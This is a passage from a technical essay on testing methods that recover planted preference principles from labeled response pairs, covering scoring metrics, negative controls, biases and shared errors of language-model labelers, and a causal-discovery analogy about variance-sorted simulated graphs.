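The annotator's mistakes also lower the score. In the experiments by Clifford and colleagues, a model that applied the same principle twice picked the same response only about 80% of the time. At that rate, even a perfectly recovered principle would score about 0.6, because the 20% of votes that disagree cancel out another 20% that agree. A program that detects the planted trait can replace the annotator for the planted principle, but the recovered principle still needs one.

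It makes sense to use both approaches and read the cases where they disagree. If two sentences produce the same votes but mean different things, one may only correlate with the other. If they seem to mean the same thing but produce different votes, the wording is probably too vague for the annotator.

### Lessons from scoring neuron descriptions

There are many other ways to compare votes, and some obvious ones work badly. Interpretability researchers have the same problem when they give a neuron, a single unit of a neural network, a description such as "pets" and check whether the neuron is active on inputs that fit it.

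*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with a neuron and pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet".

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
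| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that fit the description, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron, so "pet" and "dog" both get a perfect score. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs that fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these, so only "pet" gets a perfect score.

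Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for these two weaknesses. In the missing labels test, they deleted a random half of a correct description's labels, which made it too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random labels until the description covered twice as many inputs. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Earlier randomization tests of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a model, inspired this approach.

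Only five measures passed every test, meaning their scores fell for more than 90% of neurons in each one: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Researchers often check descriptions by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the description fits. This amounts to measuring recall, which failed the extra labels test because it never fell.

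Plain accuracy failed both tests because most neurons are rarely active. If a description fits 10 of 10,000 inputs and a researcher deletes five of those labels, accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95%, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

The choice of inputs matters too. In the extra labels test, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when the inputs were a uniform sample, but for only 60% when half of the inputs came from the neuron's most active examples. Scoring a principle mainly on pairs where it strongly applies would have the same problem.

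Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They checked how consistently each measure scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, and recall 0.67. Precision had failed the missing labels test but scored 0.80, almost as high as F1 at 0.81. The two tests are better at ruling out bad measures than at ranking the rest.

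The same tests are easy to run on principles. One natural measure is the share of identical votes on pairs where both the planted and the recovered principle apply. It fails both tests, because it stays at 100% if the experimenter replaces half of the planted principle's votes with "not applicable" or adds random votes on pairs where the planted principle does not apply. The cosine score falls to 0.71 if she deletes half the votes or adds as many random votes as the planted principle has.

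Unlike neuron descriptions, principles also need a test of direction, because they can favor or oppose a feature. If the planted principle favors sources and the recovered one opposes them, an F1 score based only on whether each principle applies would be perfect, while the cosine score would be −1.

### Precision, recall and one-to-one matching

Once the experimenter has decided what counts as a match, she can score the whole constitution. Recall is the share of planted principles that the method recovered, and precision is the share of distinct returned principles that match a planted one. If she planted three principles and the method returned five distinct ones, two of which match, recall is 67% and precision is 40%.

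An evaluator should match each planted principle to at most one returned sentence, or repeated sentences will count as additional recoveries. On the "aligned" dataset from Findeis and colleagues, which favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, the constitution with median accuracy had three sentences about giving correct information. These count as one recovered principle and two duplicates. The duplicates aren't false, but they took up two of the constitution's five places.

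Matching the closest pair first can produce a bad overall assignment. Suppose the planted principles are politeness and formality, and a method returns two descriptions, "courteous and formal" and "friendly". "Courteous and formal" scores 0.8 on politeness and 0.7 on formality, while "friendly" scores 0.75 and 0.1. Taking the 0.8 match first leaves "friendly" matched to formality, for a total of 0.9. The other assignment totals 1.45. The Hungarian algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues use to match descriptions of clusters, finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total.

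To detect direction errors, the experimenter can match principles by the absolute value of the cosine score and then check its sign. She should count reversed principles as failures but report them separately from missed ones, because a developer who trusts a reversed principle may try to correct a bias the labelers don't have and so strengthen the one they do.

Errors in weights are harder to score because choices do not determine the scale of the weights. Comparing effects on the probability of winning works better. In the design from the previous section, a table has a weight of 1.5, which raises a response's chance of beating an otherwise equal rival from 50% to 82%. A method that estimates a rise to only 73% has found an effect of 23 percentage points instead of 32. A constitution without weights can be scored only on the order of its principles, and only if that order is meant to show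 their importance.

OpenHypBench, the benchmark of planted mechanisms in *Searching for What Matters*, accepts a claimed effect size only if it is within 10% of the true one, so the estimate for tables would fail. The benchmark also gives credit for true findings that are not on the planted list. To test a hypothesis, the evaluator changes the relevant variables in the simulated system and checks whether the outcome changes as claimed.

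An experimenter who planted principles can test a recovered one directly, because she still has the program that made the labels. If a method returns "select the response with bold type", she can add bold type to one response in each pair and run the program again. The winning probabilities will not change, so the principle is false, even though it matched about 71% of the labels on the pairs where it applied.

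The best system in *Searching for What Matters* had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.51. It missed 172 of the 351 mechanisms, but it failed to identify the relevant variable in only 53 of those cases. It described the wrong form of relationship in 87 and got the size of the effect wrong in 32. With preference data, an example of the wrong form would be reporting that labelers like longer answers when they actually like answers of about 200 words. Counting this as a complete miss would hide the fact that the method had correctly identified length as the relevant variable.

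Recall also tends to rise when a method returns more principles, so comparisons should allow every method the same number. OpenHypBench did this for up to 25 proposals per task.

### Cats, lemon and the wrong color

Applying these scores to the "orthogonal" dataset from Findeis and colleagues reveals a discrepancy. According to the paper, the labels favored cats, green and lemon. The paper includes the constitutions with the best, median and worst reconstruction accuracy out of the six that the algorithm produced.

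The best constitution has one sentence favoring lemon, one favoring cats, and two favoring blue. Its fifth sentence is about emphasizing "the specific flavor mentioned", without specifying which one. The median constitution favors cats, a citrus flavor and "the calming and comforting qualities of blue". It also has vague sentences about the color's versatility and humorous interactions with pets. The worst constitution clearly favors cats, but its other four sentences name neither a color nor a preferred flavor.

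The table scores them by meaning, with the two sentences about blue in the best constitution merged into one.

| Constitution | Recovered | Reversed | Recall | Precision | Recall if blue was planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Cats, lemon | Green | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Median | Cats, lemon | Green | 67% | 40% | 100% |
| Worst | Cats | None | 33% | 20% | 33% |

The prompts used to generate the responses may indicate which T-shirt color was preferred. Each prompt has a slot for one of two items, which the paper lists as cat and dog, blue and green, and lemon and raspberry. For pets and ice cream, the preferred item comes first. If the same is true for T-shirts, the preferred color was blue.

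The reconstruction accuracy also suggests that the labels favored blue. The best constitution reproduced 29 of the 30 labels. If green had won the ten color pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo would have had to choose green in at least nine of them while following two rules favoring blue. The algorithm's testing step should also have discarded those rules, because they would have contradicted the labels.

Findeis and colleagues may have written "green over blue" when they meant the opposite, or they may have meant to favor green and reversed the labels by mistake. Their public code includes a configuration for this experiment, and they document a data format in which the "preferred_text" column records the winner of each pair. Someone should check the ten color pairs and the code that made them before deciding where the mistake is.

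The paper made a qualitative comparison, reporting that the constitutions "often closely correspond" to the planted principles. That is fair for cats and lemon, but scoring each principle, including its direction, would have shown that color was reversed in both the best and the median constitutions. When a method reverses the same principle in several runs and recovers the others, the experimenter should suspect an error in her list of planted principles.

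The recovery score would also have conflicted with the reconstruction accuracy. Each label depended on only one principle, so a constitution with the color reversed should have reproduced about 20 of the 30 labels, not 29.

A numerical score would also have shown how unclear the worst constitution was. That constitution reproduced 22 of the 30 labels, but only one of its five sentences clearly matches a planted principle. Its sentence about "a tangy treat" may have worked as a rule for lemon, which the experimenter could test by applying it to new pairs of lemon and raspberry answers.

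### Negative controls

A method that recovers every planted principle may also report principles in data that contains none. A negative control measures how often this happens.

The simplest control replaces every label with a coin flip, so any principle the method returns is false. With human data, the experimenter can instead shuffle the existing labels among the pairs. This breaks the connection between labels and responses but keeps the overall share of wins for the response in position A. She can also shuffle labels only among pairs with similar differences in length. This roughly preserves any preference for length, so a good method should return that preference and little else.

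Another control uses a trait that never varies within a pair, such as a source that both responses always contain. The annotator should then answer "not applicable" every time. Findeis and colleagues give the annotator that option, but they also tell it to vote on every rule "even if you are unsure". This instruction may lead the annotator to vote based on something else, such as the general quality of the answers.

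The orthogonal dataset happens to contain this kind of control. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo name the flavor in every ice cream answer, so both responses in each pair should mention one. Yet the worst constitution includes the rule "mentions a specific flavor (lemon, raspberry)". To pass the default filter, this rule had to apply to at least three of the 30 pairs and get more votes right than wrong.

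Controls are especially important when a method tests many candidates. In a study of possible biases, Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs. If none of the 400 were related to the labels and each applied to 100 pairs, a given candidate would have a 2.8% chance of matching at least 60 of its 100 labels. About 11 of the 400 would therefore look at least 60% accurate by luck.

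Suppose that 40 candidates reach 60% accuracy on the real labels, and an average of 11 do so on shuffled labels. The estimated false-discovery rate, the share of reported principles that are false, is 11/40, or about 28%. This estimate is slightly too high, because some of the 400 candidates are real and can't be false discoveries. If the experimenter raises the threshold to 65%, fewer than one candidate should pass by luck. If 25 still pass on the real labels, the estimated rate is about 3%.

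High accuracy is weaker evidence for a principle that rarely applies. A candidate that applies to three pairs has a one in eight chance of matching all three labels by luck. If the discoverer generated it to explain one of those labels, the chance is about one in four. The rule "does not consider personal preferences" was 100% accurate on AlpacaEval, where it applied to only about three pairs, but 42% accurate on Chatbot Arena, where it applied to about 87. To guard against such results, Findeis and colleagues retested selected principles on about 13,000 pairs and grayed out figures based on fewer than 50.

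A method that always returns five principles will return five false ones on random labels, so it needs a score cutoff. The experimenter can run it on 19 copies of the dataset with shuffled labels and record the highest score any candidate gets in each. If she accepts only principles that score higher than all 19 recorded scores, a dataset whose labels follow no principle has at most a 5% chance of producing a false one.

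The cutoff should account for coverage. If 400 unrelated candidates each apply to 600 pairs, the largest margin of correct over incorrect votes will reach about 90 in 5% of runs. In the design from the previous section, the planted rule about tables also has an expected margin of 90, so it would barely reach the cutoff. But that rule applies to only 200 pairs, so its margin is more than six standard errors above zero. Dividing each margin by the square root of the number of votes makes candidates with different coverage comparable.

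Controls also show how high a method can score without the relevant information. Zhong and colleagues tested a method for describing how the content of texts changes over time, then shuffled the order of the texts. The average F1 score fell only from 0.64 to 0.47. The texts still differed in topic, language and location, and the scoring compared each planted description with its best match among the returned ones. A method that scored 0.5 on this task would therefore have learned very little about change over time.

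A strict significance test can replace some of these runs, but only if it uses new data. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) describes a system that proposes 60 hypotheses about how two sets of texts differ and keeps those with a p-value of at most 0.001. If none of the 60 were true, only 0.06 should pass on average. But the system computes the p-values on the same portion of the data that it drew examples from when proposing the hypotheses. Some of the coincidences that suggested a hypothesis will therefore also count as evidence for it, so the average number of false discoveries may be higher than 0.06.

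## How relabeling by a language model distorts the test

When a language model labels the data by applying the planted principle, its biases and errors can make a method look better or worse than it is. They can also add preferences that nobody planted.

### One model in several roles

Applied mathematicians call a close relative of this problem an *inverse crime*. In an inverse problem, a researcher works backward from measurements to their cause, for example from scattered sound waves to the shape of the object that scattered them. Researchers often test their methods on synthetic measurements computed from a known shape. David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term in a 1992 textbook for using the same model both to compute the synthetic data and to invert them. They wanted the data to come from a solver with "no connection to the inverse solver" (quoted in Wirgin, 2004, *The inverse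 crime*).

Errors in the model can cancel out. If the equations leave out an echo, the synthetic data lack it too, so the method recovers the shape well in the test but badly from real measurements. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) warns that this inverse crime leads to overconfident solutions and exaggerated resolution. To avoid it, researchers change the model that generates the data. *AdjointFlow* (2026), for instance, trains an inversion method on waves simulated with one numerical scheme and tests it on waves simulated with less accurate ones.

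A preference test is distorted when the same language model applies the planted principle to make the labels and later applies the recovered principle to predict them. If the model mistakes sarcasm for kindness, it makes the same mistake both times, and the matching labels count as a success.

Suppose the labeler applies the planted principle correctly to 90% of pairs. The method recovers the principle word for word, but its annotator applies it correctly to only 80%. If their errors are independent, they choose the same response whenever both are right or both are wrong:

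$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

Two copies of one model with identical errors agree on 100% of pairs, whether the model is right 90% of the time or 60%. Different models usually fall somewhere in between, because they share some errors. If $a$ and $b$ are the two accuracies and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, the agreement is

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) + 2\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

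| Errors of the labeler and the annotator | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Independent | 74% |
| Correlation of 0.24 | 80% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 83% |
| As correlated as accuracies of 90% and 80% allow | 90% |
| Identical, from two copies of one model | 100% |

The two middle correlations come from measurements on other judging tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between different models, and 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.39 among nine judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

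A labeler from another model family therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one dataset on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human label. Some of these items may be hard or have doubtful human labels, so the shared errors need not come from shared training. The source of the errors hardly matters for a preference test, because any shared error raises the score.

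The experimenter can detect shared errors by checking a sample of the labels by hand to estimate how many are correct. An annotator whose errors are independent of the labeler's cannot, on average, match more labels than the labeler got right. If 90% of the labels follow the planted principle and an annotator applying that principle matches 97%, the annotator must have repeated the labeler's mistake on at least 7% of the pairs.

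Wirgin argues that the crime can still be useful. In one of his examples, a method locates a flat mirror from a single reflected wave, and the same equations produce and invert the data. The method finds the true position, but also infinitely many others spaced half a wavelength apart. A second wave with a different frequency identifies the true position. When Wirgin instead used a linear model to invert data from a quadratic one, he got a single, wrong answer.

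An experimenter can use one language model in every role for the same purpose. If two principles both reproduce every label under these ideal conditions, she cannot tell them apart using the current response pairs and needs new ones. A method that fails even under these conditions is unlikely to succeed with a different labeler.

A synthetic test that favors the methods being compared may still rank them correctly if it favors them all equally. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) makes this argument for its own synthetic images, and its ranking of methods held when the images were blurred by different amounts. But if GPT-4o makes the labels, comparing Inverse Constitutional AI running on GPT-4o with the feature-based method of Movva and colleagues would be unfair, because only Inverse Constitutional AI would share the labeler's errors.

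Even without a language model, the labels can come from the same model that the method assumes. This happens when a program draws the labels from a Bradley–Terry formula and the method fits a logistic regression to the same traits, which is another reason to include a version of the data with a flat error rate.

### The labeler's own tastes

A planted principle rarely applies to every pair. When it doesn't apply, or is too vague to decide the case, a labeler that must choose a winner will often fall back on its usual preferences.

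Suppose a language model relabels 1,000 pairs by the principle "select the kinder response". In 300 pairs, one response is kinder, and the model always picks it. In the other 700, the responses are equally kind, and the model picks the longer one 75% of the time. If length and kindness are unrelated, the kindness rule matches 300 more labels than it contradicts, while the rule "select the longer response" matches 350 more. A method that ranks principles by this margin, as Inverse Constitutional AI does, puts length first. That ranking describes the labels correctly, but the experimenter will count length as a false discovery.

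This leakage can also inflate scores. If the executor shares the labeler's bias toward long answers, it predicts many of the 700 labels without the constitution, which is another reason to report a no-constitution baseline.

Instructions alone may not prevent the leakage. Findeis and colleagues used two prompts for their executors, and both told the model to choose at random if no rule applied. Yet they say the prompt they used for the synthetic data relies on the model's knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in the constitution. The other prompt also tells the model not to follow its own opinion.

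Even a precise definition does not fully replace the one a model has learned. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) reports tests of nine language models on five datasets, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive text. Models labeled more accurately when their own explanation of the concept was close to the dataset's definition. Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes that models made with a basic prompt. Models labeled fewer texts as toxic when given a narrow definition, but they were just as confident when the definition was wrong for the task, so an experimenter can't find the bad labels by looking for low confidence.

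A small test on a Hugging Face forum, *Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer*, gives an extreme example of how labels can depend on the labeler. For one rule, a volunteer and three language models judged whether each of 100 scenes expressed an abstract state through a concrete physical detail. The volunteer said yes for 9 scenes, Grok for none, ChatGPT 5.5 for 40 and Claude Fable 5 for 78. With only one volunteer and one difficult rule, the test can't show which reading was best, but the same written principle would have produced very different datasets depending on who applied it.

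To measure leakage, the experimenter can ask the labeler to apply the opposite principle to the same pairs. In the kindness example, "select the less kind response" should reverse the 300 labels that depended on kindness and leave most of the others unchanged. If only 30% of the labels reverse, the labeler's tastes determined the rest.

A researcher can reduce leakage by letting the labeler answer "neither" and assigning those pairs' labels by coin flip. If she dropped those pairs instead, the planted principle would apply to every remaining pair, which is rarely true of human data.

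### Labels that are too regular

A language model tends to apply the same criteria consistently throughout a dataset. Human labels usually come from many people, who differ from each other and get tired or distracted.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared the two kinds of label on 10,000 pairs from the dataset MultiPref. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo had judged each pair. The researchers then had Gemini-2.5-Flash decide which response showed more of each of 40 traits, and calculated each trait's strength:

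$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}, \qquad \kappa = 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1.$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the responses differ on the trait, and agreement is the share of those pairs in which the label favors the response with more of it. A strength of 1 means that the responses differ on the trait in every pair and the label always favors the one with more of it. If the strength is negative, the label tends to favor the response with less of the trait. The table shows the five traits on which the labelers differed most, with two sets of labels for each human group.

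| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

The labelers favored the same traits, but GPT-4-Turbo's labels generally followed them most closely. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI labels may follow simpler rules. But the differences are modest. Verbosity separates about 96% of the pairs, so a strength of 0.38 means GPT-4-Turbo chose the more verbose response about 70% of the time, compared with 66% to 69% for the human groups. Another language model judged the traits, and two models may rate formality similarly, which could explain part of the gap.

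GPT-4-Turbo was giving its general preferences here. A model that follows one stated principle should be even more regular, though regularity also depends on the model. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) fitted a preference function to each evaluator's judgments and measured the error that even the best function would leave. This error was 1.251 for people, 0.321 for GPT-4o and 1.139 for Llama 3.1 70B. Irregular labels are not necessarily humanlike, since Llama was almost as irregular as people but its preferences differed from theirs about five times as much as GPT-4o's did.

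Principles are easier to find when labels follow them more consistently. The number of pairs needed to distinguish a principle from a coin flip is roughly proportional to $1/(p-0.5)^2$, where $p$ is the share of labels that follow the principle. If synthetic labels follow a principle 90% of the time and human labels follow it 65% of the time, a method needs about $(0.40/0.15)^2 \approx 7$ times as many human-labeled pairs as synthetic ones. A method that succeeds with 100 synthetic pairs may fail with 100 human-labeled pairs for this reason alone.

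The obvious remedy is to add errors until the synthetic labels are as noisy as human ones. If two labelers each depart from the planted rule independently in 22% of pairs, they agree with each other on

$$0.78^2 + 0.22^2 \approx 66\%$$

of pairs, which is close to the agreement between people on AlpacaEval. But two labelers drawn at random would agree equally often if nobody made errors and 22% of labelers held the opposite preference. In that case a good method should ideally report two groups of people, while in the other it should report one preference and some noise. The experimenter can simulate both cases by giving each artificial labeler an identity and, in one version, different weights.

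Using several language models is a poor way to simulate a crowd. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that a GPT-5 judge was closer to the average human rating than 29 of 36 participants. Averaging ratings from more people brought the result much closer to the overall average, but adding more AI judges helped only a little, probably because their ratings were less independent.

### Cues in generated pairs

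When a language model also writes the responses, its prompts can leave traces in them that predict the labels as well as the planted principle does. Simulated data in other fields have the same weakness. In causal discovery, for example, traces of the simulation can reveal which variable causes which.

In the "unaligned" dataset from Findeis and colleagues, the worse answers are preferred. One constitution for this dataset includes the rule "lacks specific details about the destination". GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the unhelpful travel answers with instructions not to name any destination, so the rule accurately describes the prompt but barely describes unhelpfulness in general. The constitutions for the "aligned" dataset also favor "willingness" and "eagerness to assist" more clearly than politeness, probably because the impolite answers were grudging offers of help.

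Such cues raise reconstruction accuracy because they recur in any held-out pairs made with the same prompts. They can also lower recovery scores if the method returns the cue instead of the principle. The experimenter can look for them by training a simple classifier on traits she did not plant, such as length, punctuation and the opening words. If the classifier predicts the labels of new pairs much better than chance, she should vary the prompts or balance the trait across winners and losers.

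Which model wrote a response can be another cue, since the labeler may prefer the style of its own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Seven of the eight judges also favored their own answers when the researchers removed the grading criteria.

Other results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama families slightly favored their own family, while a Qwen judge was harsher on its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference after comparing each judge with human ratings of the same answers and with judges from outside the family. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also found no consistent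 advantage when GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 judged written explanations. The effect seems to depend on the task and the model, so measuring it is safer than assuming it is always present.

Findeis and colleagues tested the effect of changing the annotator for Feedback Forensics by having Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat the trait judgments that Gemini-2.5-Flash had made about responses from ten models. They used responses from GPT models as a baseline because neither annotator belongs to that family. Switching from the Gemini annotator to the Claude one lowered the trait strengths of Gemini models by 0.025 on average and raised those of Claude models by 0.016.

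These averages have the signs that family bias predicts, but they are tiny. The shifts on single traits are larger, typically around 0.1 and as large as 0.54. The two annotators may also have understood some traits differently, in a way that happened to match one family's style. An experimenter can avoid much of this uncertainty by having one model write both responses in each pair and choosing a labeler from another family.

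### Principles in a model's own words

If the experimenter asks a language model for principles to plant, she will probably get clarity, warmth, concision and the like. A discoverer built on a similar model is likely to produce the same principles for almost any dataset. It can then appear to recover them from the labels even though its output depends little on the labels.

The Feedback Forensics traits are an example of how this overlap can arise. Findeis and colleagues compiled their list of 40 traits partly from the earlier results of Inverse Constitutional AI and a similar method, VibeCheck. When they later ran Inverse Constitutional AI on MultiPref, it produced near-equivalents of several traits on the list, including conciseness, formality and empathy. They don't present this as a test of recovery, and it would be a weak one, because the list was based partly on the method's own results.

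The wording also affects how well the annotator performs. Casanova and colleagues found that models label best when a definition matches their own, which suggests that principles written in a model's usual vocabulary will be unusually easy for it to apply. A real group of labelers might mean something narrower by "polite", such as using a person's title.

Runs on shuffled labels show how much the discoverer guesses. Suppose a planted principle appears among the candidates in 18 of 20 runs with the planted labels and in 12 of 20 runs with shuffled ones. The discoverer would have proposed it most of the time anyway, so the 90% recovery rate is much weaker evidence that it learned the principle from the labels. The experimenter should also write some principles herself, including a few that a model would be unlikely to suggest, such as a preference for answers that mention a body of water.

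### Label fidelity

Label fidelity is the share of synthetic labels that follow the planted principle. When it is low, a sound method can score poorly. In the earlier example, the method recovered the planted principle exactly and its annotator was right 80% of the time, yet it reproduced only 74% of the labels. An experimenter who assumed the labels were perfect would wrongly attribute the six-point difference to the method.

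The best evidence on how well language models apply single traits to response pairs comes from Feedback Forensics, by Findeis and colleagues. Two of its authors judged ten traits on 101 pairs from Chatbot Arena without seeing the AI annotators' votes. The original 2025 version used only one human labeler. For each trait, the labelers first decided whether it applied and then which response showed more of it. The table gives the share of matching choices when both sides thought the trait applied. GPT-5-mini's figures require three unanimous votes, while Gemini-2.5-Flash voted once.

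| Trait | Two humans | Gemini-2.5-Flash and humans | GPT-5-mini and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 89% | 95% | 95% |
| More structured formatting | 92% | 89% | 95% |
| More confident statements | 67% | 84% | 86% |
| More factually correct | 90% | 64% | 96% |
| Average of all ten traits | 88% | 88% | 94% |

The models seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but the comparison favors the models. When the two people chose opposite responses, the researchers treated the trait as not applicable, which removed some of the hardest pairs from the comparison. Both people had also helped write the paper, and for some traits only a few pairs counted.

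Deciding whether a trait applied was harder. The two people agreed in 82% of cases, but much of that agreement could be chance, and for politeness their agreement was barely above chance. In relabeling, if the labeler treats a principle as relevant when it isn't, the label will reflect something other than that principle.

In November 2026, the Feedback Forensics web app added six annotators' votes on the same 101 pairs, including votes from GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each annotator judged every pair in both orders, and the app also offers a version that keeps only the votes that were the same in both orders. Experimenters can therefore check current models against the same human labels and discard choices that depend on which response came first.

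Language models can also be better labelers than crowd workers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared both with trained coders on texts from 14 papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the coders averaged 0.329 and the crowd workers' averaged 0.199. Both figures are low because the texts included many contested cases.

Fidelity varies so much between principles that an average can be misleading. If Gemini-2.5-Flash relabeled pairs by factual correctness and 64% of the labels were right, a method that recovered the principle exactly and had an independent, 80% accurate annotator would reproduce only

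$$0.64 \times 0.8 + 0.36 \times 0.2 \approx 58\%$$

of the labels. That is in the range where the refined algorithm by Clifford and colleagues usually rewrites a principle, although this one was correct.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Suppose the planted principle favors the response with a source, and that response is longer in half of the pairs. A labeler that is always right when the sourced response is longer, and right 80% of the time when it is shorter, has a fidelity of 90%. The rule "select the longer response" then matches 60% of the labels. If the same number of errors fell at random, the rule would match 50%. A method that reports a weak preference for length has therefore detected a real pattern in the labels, and the experimenter would be wrong to count it as a false positive.

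### Comparing the remedies

When a program can detect a trait, checking the rule by code is the best option. It gives a fidelity of essentially 100%, keeps the labeler's tastes out of the labels, and shares no errors with the annotator. But it works only for simple traits such as length, tables and sources. Success on these does not show that a method can find a preference for kindness or honesty, traits that annotators apply less reliably.

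A labeler from another model family can handle such principles and makes the score less dependent on one model's errors. But it has its own biases and, given the correlations above, will probably share some of the annotator's mistakes. Using several labelers is more useful for checking whether the result changes with the labeler than for producing a majority label, since most of the models may make the same errors.

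Measuring fidelity does not improve the labels, but it tells the experimenter what score to expect. If people check 200 labels and find 90% correct, the standard error is about two points. She can then estimate the annotator's accuracy $b$ from its agreement $m$ with labels of fidelity $a$:

$$b = \frac{m - (1-a)}{2a - 1}.$$

With $m = 0.74$ and $a = 0.9$, this gives 80%. With two copies of one model and $m = 1$, it gives 112.5%, which is impossible, so the errors are not independent. The people who check the labels should also record whether the principle applied and whether the errors favor longer responses or a particular model's style.

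Synthetic labels are too regular, and adding realistic noise helps with this, but it doesn't correct a labeler's bias. If the experimenter doesn't know how closely the labels follow the intended principles, adding noise also makes the results harder to interpret, because she can no longer tell which errors she introduced. She should therefore add noise to labels made by code, or to model labels that people have checked and corrected.

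A researcher with a small budget could make most of the test data with rules that code can check, plus realistic noise, then add a few hundred pairs for one principle that needs judgment. She would label those pairs with a model from a different family than the models that write the responses or serve as annotator, and have people check every label. If a method does well on the code-checked rules but badly on the smaller set, she can use the checked labels to tell whether the labeling model or the method caused the poor result.

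## What causal discovery learned about simulated benchmarks

Artificial data can also reveal the planted answer through an unintended pattern. The best-documented case comes from causal discovery, which tries to infer from data which variables cause which. In 2021, researchers showed that a method that ordered variables by variance could match leading algorithms on standard tests. Preference tests may have a similar weakness, because a method could find the planted principle just by naming the most obvious difference between the responses.

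### Why the field tests on simulated graphs

Given daily records of rainfall, river levels and flood damage, a causal discovery algorithm should return a graph with an arrow from rainfall to river level and another from river level to damage. Often it has to work without experiments, and then it can't tell some graphs apart, just as some principles can't be told apart. For example, the chain from rainfall to damage and the same chain with both arrows reversed can imply the same correlations. The set of graphs that imply the same statistical independences is called a *Markov equivalence class*.

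Real datasets with a known causal graph are rare, so researchers usually simulate data. They draw a random graph, give each arrow a random weight, and compute each variable as the weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. They then run an algorithm on perhaps 1,000 simulated observations and compare its graph with the true one. A common score is the number of arrows that are missing, extra or reversed in the algorithm's graph.

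### Variance as a clue to the causal order

Suppose $x$ causes $y$, with

$$y = wx + e,$$

where $x$ and the noise $e$ are independent and both have variance 1. The variance of $y$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(e) = w^2 + 1,$$

which is greater than 1 for any nonzero weight. If $y$ in turn causes $z$ with weight $v$ and fresh noise, the variance of $z$ is $v^2(w^2+1)+1$. With both weights at 1.5, the three variances are 1, 3.25 and about 8.31.

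The variance can shrink from one step to the next. With $w = 2$ and $v = 0.5$, $y$ has a variance of 5 and $z$ has a variance of only 2.25. But benchmarks often draw the size of each weight uniformly between 0.5 and 2, so two thirds of the sizes are above 1, and a weight of that size always increases the variance along a simple chain.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) named this pattern *varsortability* in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*. They define it as the share of directed paths in the true graph that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that variance contains no information about the order. In their simulations with common settings, varsortability averaged more than 0.94. The averages were also high with nonlinear effects, ranging from 0.71 to 0.97.

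To show how much this clue helped, they wrote a deliberately simple method called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance and uses standard regression to find which earlier variables help predict each later one. On random graphs with 50 variables, it performed about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms.

NOTEARS looks for the graph with the smallest squared prediction error, which makes it sensitive to variance. In the example above with $w = 1$, the correct graph has an error of 2. The variance of $x$, which has no cause in the graph, contributes 1, and the noise in $y$ contributes the other 1. The reversed graph has an error of 2.5, because $y$ has a variance of 2 and predicting $x$ from $y$ leaves an error of 0.5. NOTEARS therefore correctly chooses the graph in which $x$ causes $y$.

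Now suppose someone records $x$ in millimeters instead of centimeters, which multiplies its variance by 100. The correct graph has an error of 100 + 1 = 101, and the reversed one has an error of 2 + 50 = 52. The algorithm would choose the wrong direction, although the causal relationship has not changed.

### What standardizing did

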